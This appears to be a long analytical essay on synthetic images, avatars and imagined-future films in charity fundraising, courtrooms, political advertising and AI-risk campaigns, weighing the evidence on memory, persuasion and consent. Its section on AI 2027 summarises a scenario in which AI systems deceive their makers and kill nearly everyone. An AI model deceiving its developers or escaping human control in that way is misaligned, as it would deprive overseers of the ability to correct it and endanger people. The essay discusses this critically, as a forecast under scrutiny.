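Synthetic images may also change what people remember. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 pictures, then showed them the pictures again after two minutes of Pac-Man. For some participants, AI had altered half of the pictures, for instance by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. All participants then answered questions about the originals of those 12 pictures. Those who had seen the originals twice gave about 2.3 wrong answers, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen the altered images and 4.6 for those who had seen AI-generated videos of the altered images.

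The second set was labelled "AI-enhanced image", but participants still made the errors. Every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced them. The label also didn't specify what had changed, and participants took the memory test within minutes.

In a later experiment, reported in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), 443 people learned of invented political scandals through homemade deepfakes, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes created false memories, but not consistently more than text did, which suggests that video is not especially likely to create them. In a follow-up with 300 people, the invented scandals had no measurable lasting effect on memories or beliefs once participants were told the truth. This is reassuring for researchers who run such studies, but most people who see such material elsewhere are never told that it is false.

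The risk of false memories is greater when a campaign alters pictures of a real place or past disaster to show what might come next, because viewers could later confuse the altered version with the real one. The risk is lower for a scenario set in 2050 because there is no original event to misremember.

### The missing trials

The experiments on labelled video concern fabricated scandals and accusations, not possible futures. Even research with current video generators has mostly focused on other questions. For example, *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney to make videos on everyday health, environmental and entertainment topics, and studied whether people could distinguish them from human-made videos and whether they would share them. It did not test whether the videos changed anyone's views.

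The most important missing study is a trial that randomly assigns people to an AI-generated film about a plausible future, a human-made film with the same content, or a plain account of the same facts, then measures moral concern, policy support and donations several weeks later. Some viewers should see no label, some an AI label, and some a notice that also states the campaign's aim and how likely the events are. Studies of AI conversations have included long follow-ups, so such a trial is feasible. The effects of those conversations faded quickly, so a questionnaire straight after the film would not be enough.

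## Charities' use of synthetic victims and spokespeople

Charities began using AI images without waiting for such trials. In November 2022, Furniture Bank, a Toronto charity that helps families who have no beds or tables, sent donors a postcard with AI-generated pictures of life in an unfurnished home. Amnesty International, Plan International, the World Health Organization and WWF have also used AI images.

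Campaigns like these show what organisations make outside research studies, and how people respond when they aren't paid to take part. They are weak evidence that AI images caused a response, because a charity rarely sends half of its donors an ordinary photograph for comparison. The well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because they drew attention when somebody objected, and an AI image that passes for a photograph attracts no complaints or news coverage.

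### What people say about the images

The largest collection comes from *Artificial Authenticity* (2026), for which researchers at the University of East Anglia analysed 171 AI-generated images from 17 organisations. Nearly 70 per cent of the images were meant to look like photographs, and 85 per cent were captioned as AI-generated. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many of children. Another 35 were about the environment and 32 about human rights.

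These figures describe the collection better than they describe charities in general. Kershaw points out in *Compared to What?*, a defence of the Furniture Bank campaign, that 39 of the 171 images are Furniture Bank's own. If the researchers counted all 39 as images of poverty, the other 16 organisations contributed only 12 images of poverty between them.

The Saltways, a company that makes films for charities, surveyed 116 professionals, and the results give a rough idea of how common the practice is. According to Charity Digital's *AI image guidelines for charities*, 16.4 per cent of charities in the survey used AI images, which would be 19 of the 116. The Saltways' founder, Bracegirdle (2026), adds in *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* that smaller organisations in particular were using them regularly.

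The East Anglia researchers also read more than 400 comments from public social media threads where people had shared AI charity images (Civil Society, *Rise in AI 'poverty porn' hurting charity sector, research warns*, 2026). Of these, 141 were about authenticity and the ethics of AI, and 122 were about how well the images were made. Only 80, fewer than a fifth, were about the cause. The researchers conclude that AI draws attention away from the people a campaign is meant to help.

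That may be right, but the count alone can't establish it, because there is no matching count for ordinary charity photographs. Perhaps few people discuss famine under those either. The choice of threads also affects the count. PetaPixel's *Charity Allegedly Uses AI Images in Advertisements* (2023) described a popular Reddit thread whose title asked whether the British charity Charity Right had used AI-generated images. People who open a thread with that title will mostly talk about AI. Commenters are also a small and vocal part of any audience, and many of them may never have given to the charity.

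The researchers report that captions did not protect organisations from a backlash. Here too, the charities chose which images to caption, so the captioned and uncaptioned campaigns may have differed in other ways. The experiments on labels are better evidence of whether captions offer protection.

The comments are more useful for showing what people object to. When a charity hadn't disclosed its use of AI, commenters searched the pictures for flaws. WWF Denmark's critics called it "ecocidal" to promote sustainability with software that uses so much energy. Others welcomed AI images as a way to spare vulnerable people from exploitation.

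### Stereotypes

Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has collected more than 100 AI-generated images of extreme poverty. He calls them "poverty porn 2.0", according to PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025). Critics use "poverty porn" for pictures that exploit poor people's suffering to raise money. The phrase also appears in the full title of a commentary by Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues, *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era* (2025). Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* quotes Alenichev's argument that the images copy a "visual grammar of poverty", with empty plates and cracked earth.

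Image generators learn from existing pictures, so a short request tends to produce whatever those pictures most often show. For *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) asked Midjourney for "doctors help children in Africa", and one of the doctors in the picture they published is an elephant. A single picture doesn't show how often this happens, and a collection of poverty images can't show how often charities use AI to depict other subjects. A fair test would compare random samples of charities' AI images and photographs.

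Using photographs instead of synthetic images also raises ethical problems. In the 2024 study *Assembling a global health image*, photographers who work for health organisations described staging and re-enacting stereotypical scenes for marketing. Written consent did not remove the ethical problems with how they made the pictures. Reda Sadki blames the aid sector's colonial mindset rather than the software, and argues that organisations should be accountable for the campaigns they approve.

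Sadki has a point, since somebody has to write the prompt and approve the picture. But AI makes bad habits much easier to follow. A photographer has to find a child, travel there and ask someone's permission, and any of these steps may change the picture. Buying from a stock image site requires none of these steps. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped*, describes a market in ready-made pictures and clips of starving children and refugees. The sellers clearly label them as AI-generated, so buyers know, but a donor who sees one in an appeal will know only if the charity keeps the label.

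### Amnesty's protesters

In spring 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian account posted three AI-generated images to mark two years since mass protests in Colombia, during which police had reportedly killed at least 40 people. In one, riot police manhandle a woman draped in the Colombian flag. Her face is slightly blurred, and the flag's colours are in the wrong order. Every image carried a notice that AI had produced it, according to Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*.

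Amnesty wanted to protect the protesters. It said some who had shown their faces were still at risk and that the authorities were treating some as criminals. After consulting partner organisations in Colombia, it concluded that real photographs could expose people to reprisals.

Photojournalists objected to Amnesty International's AI-generated images of protesters and human rights abuses in Colombia. USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors* reports that Juancho Torres, a photojournalist in Bogotá, asked what credibility an organisation has once it publishes AI images. Others feared that such images would help authoritarian governments that already dismiss real footage of abuses as fake (CathNews' *Amnesty International uses AI generated images of Colombian human rights abuses* (2023)). Amnesty took the pictures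 down, and one of its directors, Erika Guevara Rosas, said it did not want the criticism to distract from the victims.

This objection holds even if nobody mistakes the pictures for photographs. A human rights group needs people to believe its evidence when a government denies it, and a government can now point out that the group has published invented scenes of police violence. News reports of the case describe this as a fear, not as something a government did. Even so, the possible harm is greater for Amnesty than for a charity that collects furniture, because so much of Amnesty's work depends on evidence that somebody wants to discredit.

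Amnesty's need to keep protesters anonymous is a good reason not to show real faces, but a weaker one for using realistic images, because a drawing hides a protester's identity just as well. Amnesty said that it never meant the images to pass for photographs and had deliberately left imperfections in them, but viewers can easily miss such clues. Charity Right left deliberate mistakes in its own AI images and found that only a minority of commenters noticed them. Bond, a British network of aid organisations, says in *Artificial authenticity*, its summary of the East Anglia research, that clearly stylised pictures tend to be better received.

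### Charity Right's test

Charity Right, which provides school meals, is unusual because it compared AI images with photographs. During Ramadan in 2023, it ran adverts on Reddit for each country where it works, with the same message but two kinds of picture. Its own staff had taken some of the pictures on location, and Midjourney had generated the others. The charity did not label the AI images, because it thought that a label would make the results less clear. Charity Right's *AI vs Team* (2023) gives these results:

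| | AI images | Field photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 486,901 | 342,247 |
| Clicks | 723 | 815 |
| Click rate, as published | 0.21% | 0.24% |
| Click rate, recalculated from the rows above | 0.15% | 0.24% |

The published rate for the AI images doesn't match the charity's own counts. By those counts, people clicked on the photographs about 60 per cent more often than on the AI images, a much larger difference than the charity announced. With so many views, chance is unlikely to explain it. But the AI adverts appeared 42 per cent more often, and an advertising platform doesn't necessarily show two adverts to similar people, so some of the difference may reflect who saw each picture.

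Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, gives a quite different later account. It describes a test on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in the same Ramadan, comparing a photograph of a girl in Sudan with an AI version of the same scene. The two kinds of image had very similar click rates and raised almost the same amount of money, although Abbas gives no sums. The two accounts may describe separate tests. They also differ on what happened next. Abbas writes that the charity revealed the AI images afterwards and asked Reddit users for their opinions, whereas the charity's own 2023 article says that it decided to stay out of the discussion. By then, Reddit users had noticed details such as a hand with a missing finger and worked out that the images were AI-generated.

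One charity's trial gives some reason to think that photographs attract more clicks, but no good reason to think that they raise more money. The trial can't show whether a charity's reputation suffers over several years, which is what critics worry about most. One Reddit user asked how anyone could believe that donations were feeding hungry children if the charity couldn't photograph one. For this donor, a photograph was partly proof that the charity was really there, which an AI image can't provide, however moving it is.

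The test also shows where stereotypes can come from. Charity Right wanted the children in the AI images to look unhappy, to match the adverts' message, and the software could generate sad children on request. The charity remarked that real children can't switch emotions when a photographer asks.

### The case for invented people

Kershaw explains that Furniture Bank had never photographed clients in their homes because that would have meant recording people at their lowest point. Its only pictures were of empty rooms. The charity used AI images to illustrate stories that clients had voluntarily written and submitted over twenty years. The images cost $600, while a photo campaign would have cost about $60,000. The charity disclosed that the images weren't real in the campaign's name, "The Picture Isn't Real, But The Reality Is".

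This is a good answer to critics who assume a charity always chooses between a real person and a fake one. No family had to be photographed in a bare apartment, and no child will later find pictures of that hardship online. Kershaw also describes limits the charity set for itself in 2023, including bans on AI video of clients' experiences and on AI images in place of real photographs of its clients, programmes or staff.

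This is only a partial answer, because the charity could have hired an illustrator or printed a client's own words beside a picture of an empty room. A client who offers a written story hasn't necessarily agreed to a realistic picture of it, and the picture may change details that mattered to them. The charity could show clients the picture before publishing it and let them decide whether to allow its use.

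The East Anglia researchers found that donors often want to see an "authentic witness" even when this means less privacy for the people pictured. The finding helps predict donations, but charities aren't obliged to satisfy that preference, and it is a weak reason to photograph a suffering child who would rather not be seen.

### A refugee made of data

Unlike a picture, a talking avatar makes statements on behalf of the people it represents. The United Nations University built two as an experiment. "Ask Amina" plays a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and "Ask Abdalla" plays a fighter in the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese armed group. Software that the project calls an "anthropologist agent" collects material about their circumstances, and a language model uses it to answer questions in character. When a reporter asked Amina how she had come to the camp, she said she had fled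 Al Junaynah in June 2023 and was trying to keep her children safe (404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*). Amina is fictional, so her account isn't true, although thousands of people could truthfully give a similar one.

The United Nations University presented the avatars as a way to collect survey data in dangerous places, prepare for negotiations, and simulate discussions within a community. They were not for raising money. Eduardo Albrecht, who led the work, reports in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025) that Amina correctly answered 80 per cent of questions about nutrition, aid for refugees and the conflict, judged against real survey data that had not been part of her material.

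That score still means that one answer in five was wrong, and Amina presumably gave the wrong answers as fluently as the right ones. The researchers could find the errors only because somebody had already surveyed real refugees. In places without a survey, where an avatar would be most useful, nobody could tell which answers were wrong. Amina also gives only one person's answer, so it can't show how much refugees disagree, as a survey can. In the climate persuasion experiment, AI simulations of real people greatly overstated those people's responses.

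At a workshop on the project, aid workers and mediators raised a more basic objection. Some said that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Participants also worried that the avatars might play down suffering or reinforce biases. Albrecht (2025) accepts much of this, and the working paper *Does the United Nations need agents?* recommends that the communities concerned share control of the avatars and have the power to approve or change what they say. For Amina, that would involve refugee-led organisations from Darfur.

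A charity can let people speak for themselves without raising less money. *Who Owns the Story?* (Crombie and Girling, 2022) tested two fundraising packs with the health charity Amref. Patrick Malachi, a community health worker in Nairobi, took the pictures for one pack, told the story in his own words and made all the editorial decisions. Amref produced the other with a professional photographer. The packs went to about 1,800 supporters in total, and Malachi's raised more, according to the University of East Anglia. This was a single mailing, and the packs differed in many ways, so it doesn't prove that first-hand stories always do better, but it is evidence against the assumption that donors need a professional, or a machine, to speak for the people they help.

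### Speaking for the dead

Dead people can't step in to speak for themselves. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, 37, at a red light in Arizona. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, told NPR that she struggled to write a statement for the 2025 sentencing and kept imagining what her brother would say (Michigan Public, 2025). She wrote a script for him, and the family used AI to make a video of him delivering it.

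Ten people spoke for Pelkey at the hearing, and the video came last. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses his killer in court* reports that it opened with "I'm a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI". The avatar then told Horcasitas that in another life they probably could have been friends, and that he believed in forgiveness. Judge Todd Lang said "I love that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports that he then imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecutors had asked for.

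The avatar expressed forgiveness, the family asked for the maximum sentence, and the judge gave a longer sentence than the prosecutors had requested. These facts don't show whether the video lengthened the sentence, shortened it or had no effect.

The judge said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character he had heard about that day, although Pelkey's sister had written the script that expressed it. But he also told the family that they had let Pelkey speak from the heart "as you saw it" (News-Press NOW), so he clearly knew the view was theirs. He was an experienced judge and had just heard the avatar introduce itself as AI. His remarks suggest that someone can know who wrote a statement and still credit it to the person whose face delivers it.

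Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts at the University of Waterloo, saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because a judge, not a jury, watched the video (OPB (2025)). Arizona also lets victims give their statements in any digital format. Horcasitas's lawyers have appealed. They argue that the judge should not have allowed the video, while the state and the family reply that it was clearly credited to the sister and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings (Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026)). In July 2026 the case was still pending, and the judges were due to confer on 5 August (Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026)).

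Families have also sent recreated voices to lawmakers. In February 2024, the American campaign groups Change the Ref and March for Our Lives launched the Shotline, which let people send members of Congress phone messages in the AI-generated voices of victims of gun violence. The messages asked for stricter gun laws. Attributing this view to the victims is harder to justify than attributing forgiveness to Pelkey in his video. Pelkey's sister may have known whether he was a forgiving man, but one of the Shotline's voices belonged to a ten-year-old, who is unlikely to have had a considered view on gun legislation.

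### Who may authorise a voice

Permission to depict living people has to come from them if they are able to give it. It is harder to say who can give permission for a group. Even if one refugee organisation approves Amina, other refugees from Darfur may feel that she represents them poorly, and they have no obvious way to have her withdrawn. Charities can avoid most of this difficulty by using AI to present a named person's own testimony with that person's consent, perhaps with a different face for safety.

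Close relatives are the natural choice to speak for the dead, because they knew the person and have suffered the loss. But they have their own wishes and can disagree with each other. Wales's script is easier to trust because it differed from what the family wanted. If Pelkey's avatar had demanded the maximum sentence, the judge would have had much less reason to think he was hearing more than the family's own request. Letters, messages and recordings from the person's life can provide some check on a script, if it keeps to subjects the person actually discussed.

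Parents can usually consent on behalf of a young child, and the parents in the letters experiment supplied their children's names themselves. But a parent's authority covers the child's present welfare and probably does not extend to the opinions the child will hold at 35.

Animals and people not yet born leave no such record, and nobody can claim to know them personally. Others can know some of their interests. A biologist can show that a hen suffers in a small cage, and a climate scientist can estimate how hot a city will be in 2050. Neither can find out what the hen thinks of a farming law or whether people in 2050 would have wanted their grandparents to pay a carbon tax. An avatar that speaks in the first person blurs the difference between interests and opinions, because it presents a political opinion as first-hand testimony.

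A group that opposes climate taxes could easily answer the climate letters with its own letter from Pat, unemployed in 2050 because of those taxes. No relative or diary could show which Pat is false. Readers would have to compare the evidence behind the two letters, but neither letter contains it. An advocate who speaks about future people in their own name, as a court-appointed guardian does for an infant, has to supply that evidence and can be questioned about it. However, campaigns may be reluctant to give up first-person stories, since the AI fundraiser in Talhelm's experiment raised far more when it told the story as its own.

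## Imagined futures in politics and in the debate over AI

A campaign about the future has no victim to photograph, so its makers have to invent one or show a world that doesn't exist yet. Film-makers did both with actors and paint before they had generative AI.

### Two films made without generative AI

The film *Slaughterbots* (2017) opens with a fictional product launch, where an executive shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills them with a small explosive charge. News reports then show swarms of these drones murdering politicians and students, and nobody can tell who sent them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, made the film with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They showed it at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Russell explains at the end of the film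 that the drones only combine existing technologies, and asks for a ban.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, criticised the film in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that someone could build a small drone that kills. But he said the massacres would also require governments to mass-produce such drones, fail to find a defence against them and lose control of their stocks, and terrorists to be capable of a coordinated attack on that scale. He thought these assumptions ranged from questionable to fanciful. Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine that mass production was exactly what a treaty would prevent.

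A viewer can learn more about the size of the risk from this exchange than from the film, because Scharre separates steps that the film presents as one, all of which would have to happen for its scenario to come true. Cheap drones have since killed large numbers of people in Ukraine, usually with a person choosing the target. This supports the film's warning about small, cheap weapons more than its warning about anonymous swarms.

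The other film shows a future that its makers want. *A Message From the Future With Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez* (Klein and Crabapple, 2019) introduces a seven-minute film, illustrated by Crabapple, in which the congresswoman looks back from a couple of decades ahead on a Green New Deal that succeeded. The Green New Deal was then a rough plan to cut emissions quickly while reshaping the economy. Klein and Crabapple thought the biggest obstacle was people's doubt that humanity could change so much so fast, and they blamed novels and Hollywood films for deepening this doubt by taking ecological collapse for granted. They wanted the art to come before the law and help win support for it.

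Later experiments give their theory little support, since parents found the good future less likely after reading the letters from 2050 than after reading a plain list. A film with a famous narrator may do better than a letter, but it may mostly please people who already like the narrator.

The aims of both films are clear. Russell asks for a treaty on screen, and Ocasio-Cortez was the Green New Deal's best-known sponsor, so a skeptical viewer can tell who is trying to persuade them and what for.

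### A party's picture of its opponent's second term

In April 2023, on the day Joe Biden announced his re-election campaign, the Republican National Committee released a short advertisement called "Beat Biden". It showed China invading Taiwan, hundreds of regional banks closing, crowds crossing the southern border, and soldiers in a San Francisco shut down by crime and drugs. Newsreader-style voices announced each event. The committee made all the images with AI and disclosed this in a small on-screen notice. The YouTube caption described a "possible future" if Biden won.

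The advertisement gave no reason why Biden's re-election would lead to any of this, and it did not compare the risk under Biden with the risk under anyone else, which is what a voter needs. If an invasion of Taiwan had a 5 per cent chance under one president and a 4 per cent chance under the other, the pictures would mostly show a danger that voters faced either way, and the election would change the risk by only one percentage point. The AI notice was accurate, but it provided neither the missing reasons nor the comparison.

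Nobody can check the advertisement's forecast either, because Biden left the race in 2024 and the second term it depicted never took place. Any "if they win" scenario gives its maker this advantage, because if the campaign succeeds, the opponent loses and the forecast is never tested.

Comparable advertisements are harder to find in the 2026 midterm campaign. The Texas Tribune reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube advertisements by candidates for high-profile offices in the Texas primaries and found many uses of AI. The advertisements show Senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, a state representative as an ally of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, and a Democratic candidate turning into a vampire called "Taxula". Jasmine Crockett appears among a crowd of supporters that is probably synthetic. None of the advertisements the newspaper describes shows what would happen after the election.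 Mocking opponents seems to have been a more common use of AI than depicting the future, though the review covers only one state's primaries and is weak evidence about the general election elsewhere.

Some campaigns went further and released synthetic videos of their opponents speaking. *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (Hurt and Skeet, 2025) describes a video by Mike Collins's Senate campaign in Georgia in which his opponent, Jon Ossoff, appears to make an admission he never made, that he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Another video, by the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, showed a synthetic Senator Chuck Schumer with a manic grin speaking a real quotation from him.

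A reporter can check these deepfakes against a recording, which nobody could do in 2023 with the Republicans' pictures of closed banks. Hurt and Skeet write that "a disclaimer on a lie does not undo the lie". That is true of the Ossoff video but fits "Beat Biden" less well, because the notice there corrected the one thing a viewer could have mistaken for fact.

A video from Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York is a borderline example of an imagined future. The video, which the campaign later deleted, showed invented criminals endorsing Zohran Mamdani. The criminals speak in the present, but a viewer could easily take them as a hint of how the city would look under Mamdani. Hurt and Skeet call them racist caricatures, and the video could work as caricature without showing a plausible future.

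### AI 2027

Warnings about AI are a good test of how to judge imagined futures, because many of the people who make these warnings also build AI, invest in it or campaign about it.

The most detailed warning is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. In the story, AI systems at a fictional company called OpenBrain take over its research and improve themselves quickly, and evidence emerges that they are deceiving their makers. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and humans keep control, though a small group of them holds enormous power.

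*AI 2027* shows how sure its writers were more clearly than most stories do. It came with their forecasting models and an offer of prizes for rival scenarios. The writers also explained that 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of AI that outperforms people generally, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

That distinction is easy to miss, and many readers missed it. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 a 15 per cent chance and 2029 a 10 per cent chance, and spreads the other 55 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that the event comes later, and the total chance doesn't reach 50 per cent until after 2029. A story has to happen on some date, so the authors had a reason to pick the most likely one, but they also put it in the title, which is the part that people remember.

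Critics also attacked the models. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal argued that the growth curve behind the timelines had little empirical support. The authors conceded some faults and revised the model. That November, Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the story and gave his estimate as around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. He wrote this before the rapid progress of 2026, so a later revision to an earlier date would not be surprising.

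"AI 2027" deserves credit for revising its forecast in public, but the revision doesn't change the story people have already read. Someone who read it in April 2025 and never returned to it probably still has the original date in mind. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, read it and mentioned it in an interview that May. It is not known whether it changed his views on policy.

### Anthropic's advertisements

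Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, ran two campaigns in 2026 that drew on fears about AI. The first and simpler one ran at the Super Bowl in February. Its films were set in a near future where advertisements interrupt people's most private conversations with AI. The makers wanted to make "the threat of ad-funded AI feel immediate", according to the campaign's entry for the D&AD awards, a British prize for advertising and design (D&AD's *A Time and a Place*). The agency Mother created the films and Jeff Low directed them, according to Creative Salon's *Claude Asks The Big Questions In Darkly Comedic Films*.

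The threat came from a competitor, OpenAI, which had announced that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) quotes the marketing professor Scott Galloway, who called Anthropic's promise to carry no advertisements a classic brand strategy that OpenAI could not easily refute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the films dishonest and wrote that his company would never run advertisements in the way they depicted. The commercial motive was plain. Anyone who uses ChatGPT can see how its advertisements turn out, so this is one of the few future scenarios that its audience can check.

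The July campaign is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) introduces a film made from the hopes and concerns of "people we've spoken with". The company travelled across the United States to collect them, according to the campaign page, *There’s hope in hard questions*. Voices in the film ask whether AI can be trusted and what work will mean if AI takes almost all the jobs. The questions change direction about halfway through (Fast Company's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*), and the tagline offers hope.

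The images in an Anthropic ad caused the trouble. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a film that opens on a burning house, then shows software scanning the faces in a crowd. When a voice asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The ad aired during a World Cup quarter-final. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire.

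The evidence suggests that the film was made by ordinary production methods rather than with AI. Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* credits Mother again, with Myles McAuliffe as director. *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), by the picture research firm STALKR, describes a montage of still photographs, from snapshots to photojournalism, and long negotiations to license them. STALKR supplied much of the imagery but not all of it, so the rest could include some AI-generated pictures, though neither account mentions any.

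The film never explains how the world would get from a chatbot to a cemetery, so it isn't a full scenario. Landymore reads the headstones as an admission that AI could kill everyone. That is a natural reading, but Anthropic doesn't make that claim in its announcement. It lists public concerns about jobs, creative work, human agency and AI in the wrong hands, but not about AI escaping human control. The half-second shot of headstones can suggest extinction without committing the company to saying that it could happen or how likely it is.

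### Films credited to Claude

In November 2026, films about AI that credited an AI model began to circulate. The best documented is *Fable*, a four-minute musical in which a singer named Claudia reads bedtime stories on the night of her release. She presents each fear about AI as one of these stories, using figures such as Red Riding Hood's wolf and Snow White's mirror, then closes the book with a different ending. The tagline is a request that people be kind to what they make, because "It's listening". Claudia is an unusual synthetic person because she represents software rather than an absent human. *Claudia, the character*, on claudia.gallery, describes her as "an AI who looks like a person".

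The film's credit is "written, painted and directed by Claude Fable 5.2", but the production record in claudia.gallery's *Fable* (2026) also lists work by other models and a person. Claude wrote the lyrics, painted the set designs in code and ran the production. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst made the stills, Seedance 2.5 made the video and Suno made the song. A person who goes by anabology wrote the brief and approved the plan. Their only note after seeing the first version was that it had the wrong song. Claude had chosen the recording without hearing it, and it turned out to be the worst of the fourteen. The page describes the film as fan work with no connection to Anthropic.

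The published cost is about $210 at list prices, or a little under a dollar per second of the finished film. That covers 61 stills ($7.93) and 84 video takes ($202.23), but apparently not Claude, Suno, another 23 takes made in a separate app or anabology's time. The two versions took just over eight hours to make.

The same person had made a dystopian short in about 12 hours with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. DoNews' *Opus5.5真能拍电影，Seedance危险了*, a Chinese technology column, points out that Opus planned and edited the film, but Midjourney supplied the images.

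Another November film is much less well documented. In *Um…AI Might be Trying to Tell Us Something*, Sinclair (2026), who runs a climate blog, shared a video that an X user had called the most ominous he had ever seen about AI. Sinclair credits Claude Fable with writing and producing the video, but does not give a source for this or say what a person contributed.

Crediting an AI with a film about the danger of AI can lead people to treat the film as insider testimony, as his headline shows. A language model will write a menacing script or a soothing one depending on the brief, and *Fable* and the film that Sinclair shared apparently differ in this way. To learn about the model's own leanings, someone would have to give it many neutral briefs and see which kind of film it tended to make. Even a consistent tendency could come from its training data, which contain many stories about dangerous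 robots.

A company can also use AI to warn about AI and profit from the warning. In February 2026, the Belgian startup AiCandy released a mock advertisement for "Energym", a gym where people who have lost their jobs to AI pedal to generate electricity for AI. Its salesmen are AI-generated, older versions of Altman, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos (Semafor, *New AI-generated videos push boundaries*, 2026). *Viral deepfake ad casts Musk, Bezos, and Altman as corpulent overlords* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports in its headline the creator's view that the best jokes tell the truth. AiCandy is also a video agency, so a viral AI video can help it find clients.

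### Belief and self-interest

Many critics think that warnings from AI companies are really advertisements. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that because investors have put enormous sums into AI, the companies need to be selling something enormously powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and insisted that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by 2030. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but he argues that a sincere warning can still help to sell the product, whether or not anyone intends it to.

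There are reasons to doubt that fear sells AI. Griffin, in *AI might finally have its first good ad campaign*, finds it strange marketing, since it tells people that they may die or lose their jobs and gives them nothing in particular to do about it. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and describes themes of empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies mostly sell AI to consumers as a convenience. Fear may work better on investors, governments and job applicants, who have more reason to care how powerful the technology is. An experiment could test part of this by showing people either a warning or an ordinary commercial and measuring how capable they think the product is, whether they would pay for it and whether they want it regulated.

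A company's statements about AI can be sincere and also serve its interests, without any one person being a hypocrite. People who think AI is dangerous and important are more likely to found or join a company that works on it. The company's researchers hold many sincere opinions, and its marketing department chooses which opinions to publicise. Each sentence in the resulting advertisement may be something that somebody at the company believes, even though the selection serves the company's interests. Campaign groups are selective in a similar way. For example, a non-profit that wants a treaty has no reason to open its film with the best available defence against drones.

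A viewer who decides that the makers of a scenario are sincere has learned little about whether they are right. A fear can also be well founded even when someone profits from it, as smoke alarm companies profit from the fear of fire. Viewers would be helped by evidence from people who have no stake in the answer, together with the maker's own probabilities and the assumptions behind them. *AI 2027* came with its probabilities and assumptions, while "Beat Biden" and Anthropic's July film came with neither these nor independent evidence.

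Sincerity is easier to judge when people stand to lose something by acting on their beliefs. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI said only later that it would not take the shares away. His refusal is good evidence that he believed his warnings, but it is not evidence about what will happen in 2027.

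A company also spends money on advertisements, but it expects to earn that money back. Anthropic has promised to report publicly what it does about people's questions and where it falls short, and those reports will be a better test. They will be stronger evidence than the film if they describe decisions that lost the company revenue or delayed a product for safety's sake. If they mostly describe things it would have done anyway, Serazio's reading becomes more plausible.

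### When every side can make a film

A local campaign group could answer a national party's film in a day by making its own for about $210. Optimists can hope that the two films would cancel out, since in older experiments on imagined events, explaining a second outcome weakened the effect of the first.

For opposing scenarios to balance out, people need to see both at about the same time. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that opposing messages tended to cancel out when people saw them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people leaned towards the last one they heard, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. The effects of AI persuasion also fade, so a campaign would do best to release its most frightening scenario just before the vote, when its opponents have no time to reply. Social media feeds also tend to show people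 the side they already favour.

The contest remains unequal even when production is cheap. Anyone can make a film without paying for a studio, but a slot during the Super Bowl still costs millions of dollars, so the advantage now belongs to people who can pay to reach an audience. People without money can still hope that strangers will share their film, which favors the most shocking or funniest futures. The Energym video spread this way.

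Katie Sanders, the editor of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told The Texas Tribune that people who can't trust what they see may become inclined to believe nothing. Some doubt about future scenarios would be healthy, because a picture's realism is not evidence about the future. But people with well-founded warnings would be doubted too, because their films would look like everyone else's.

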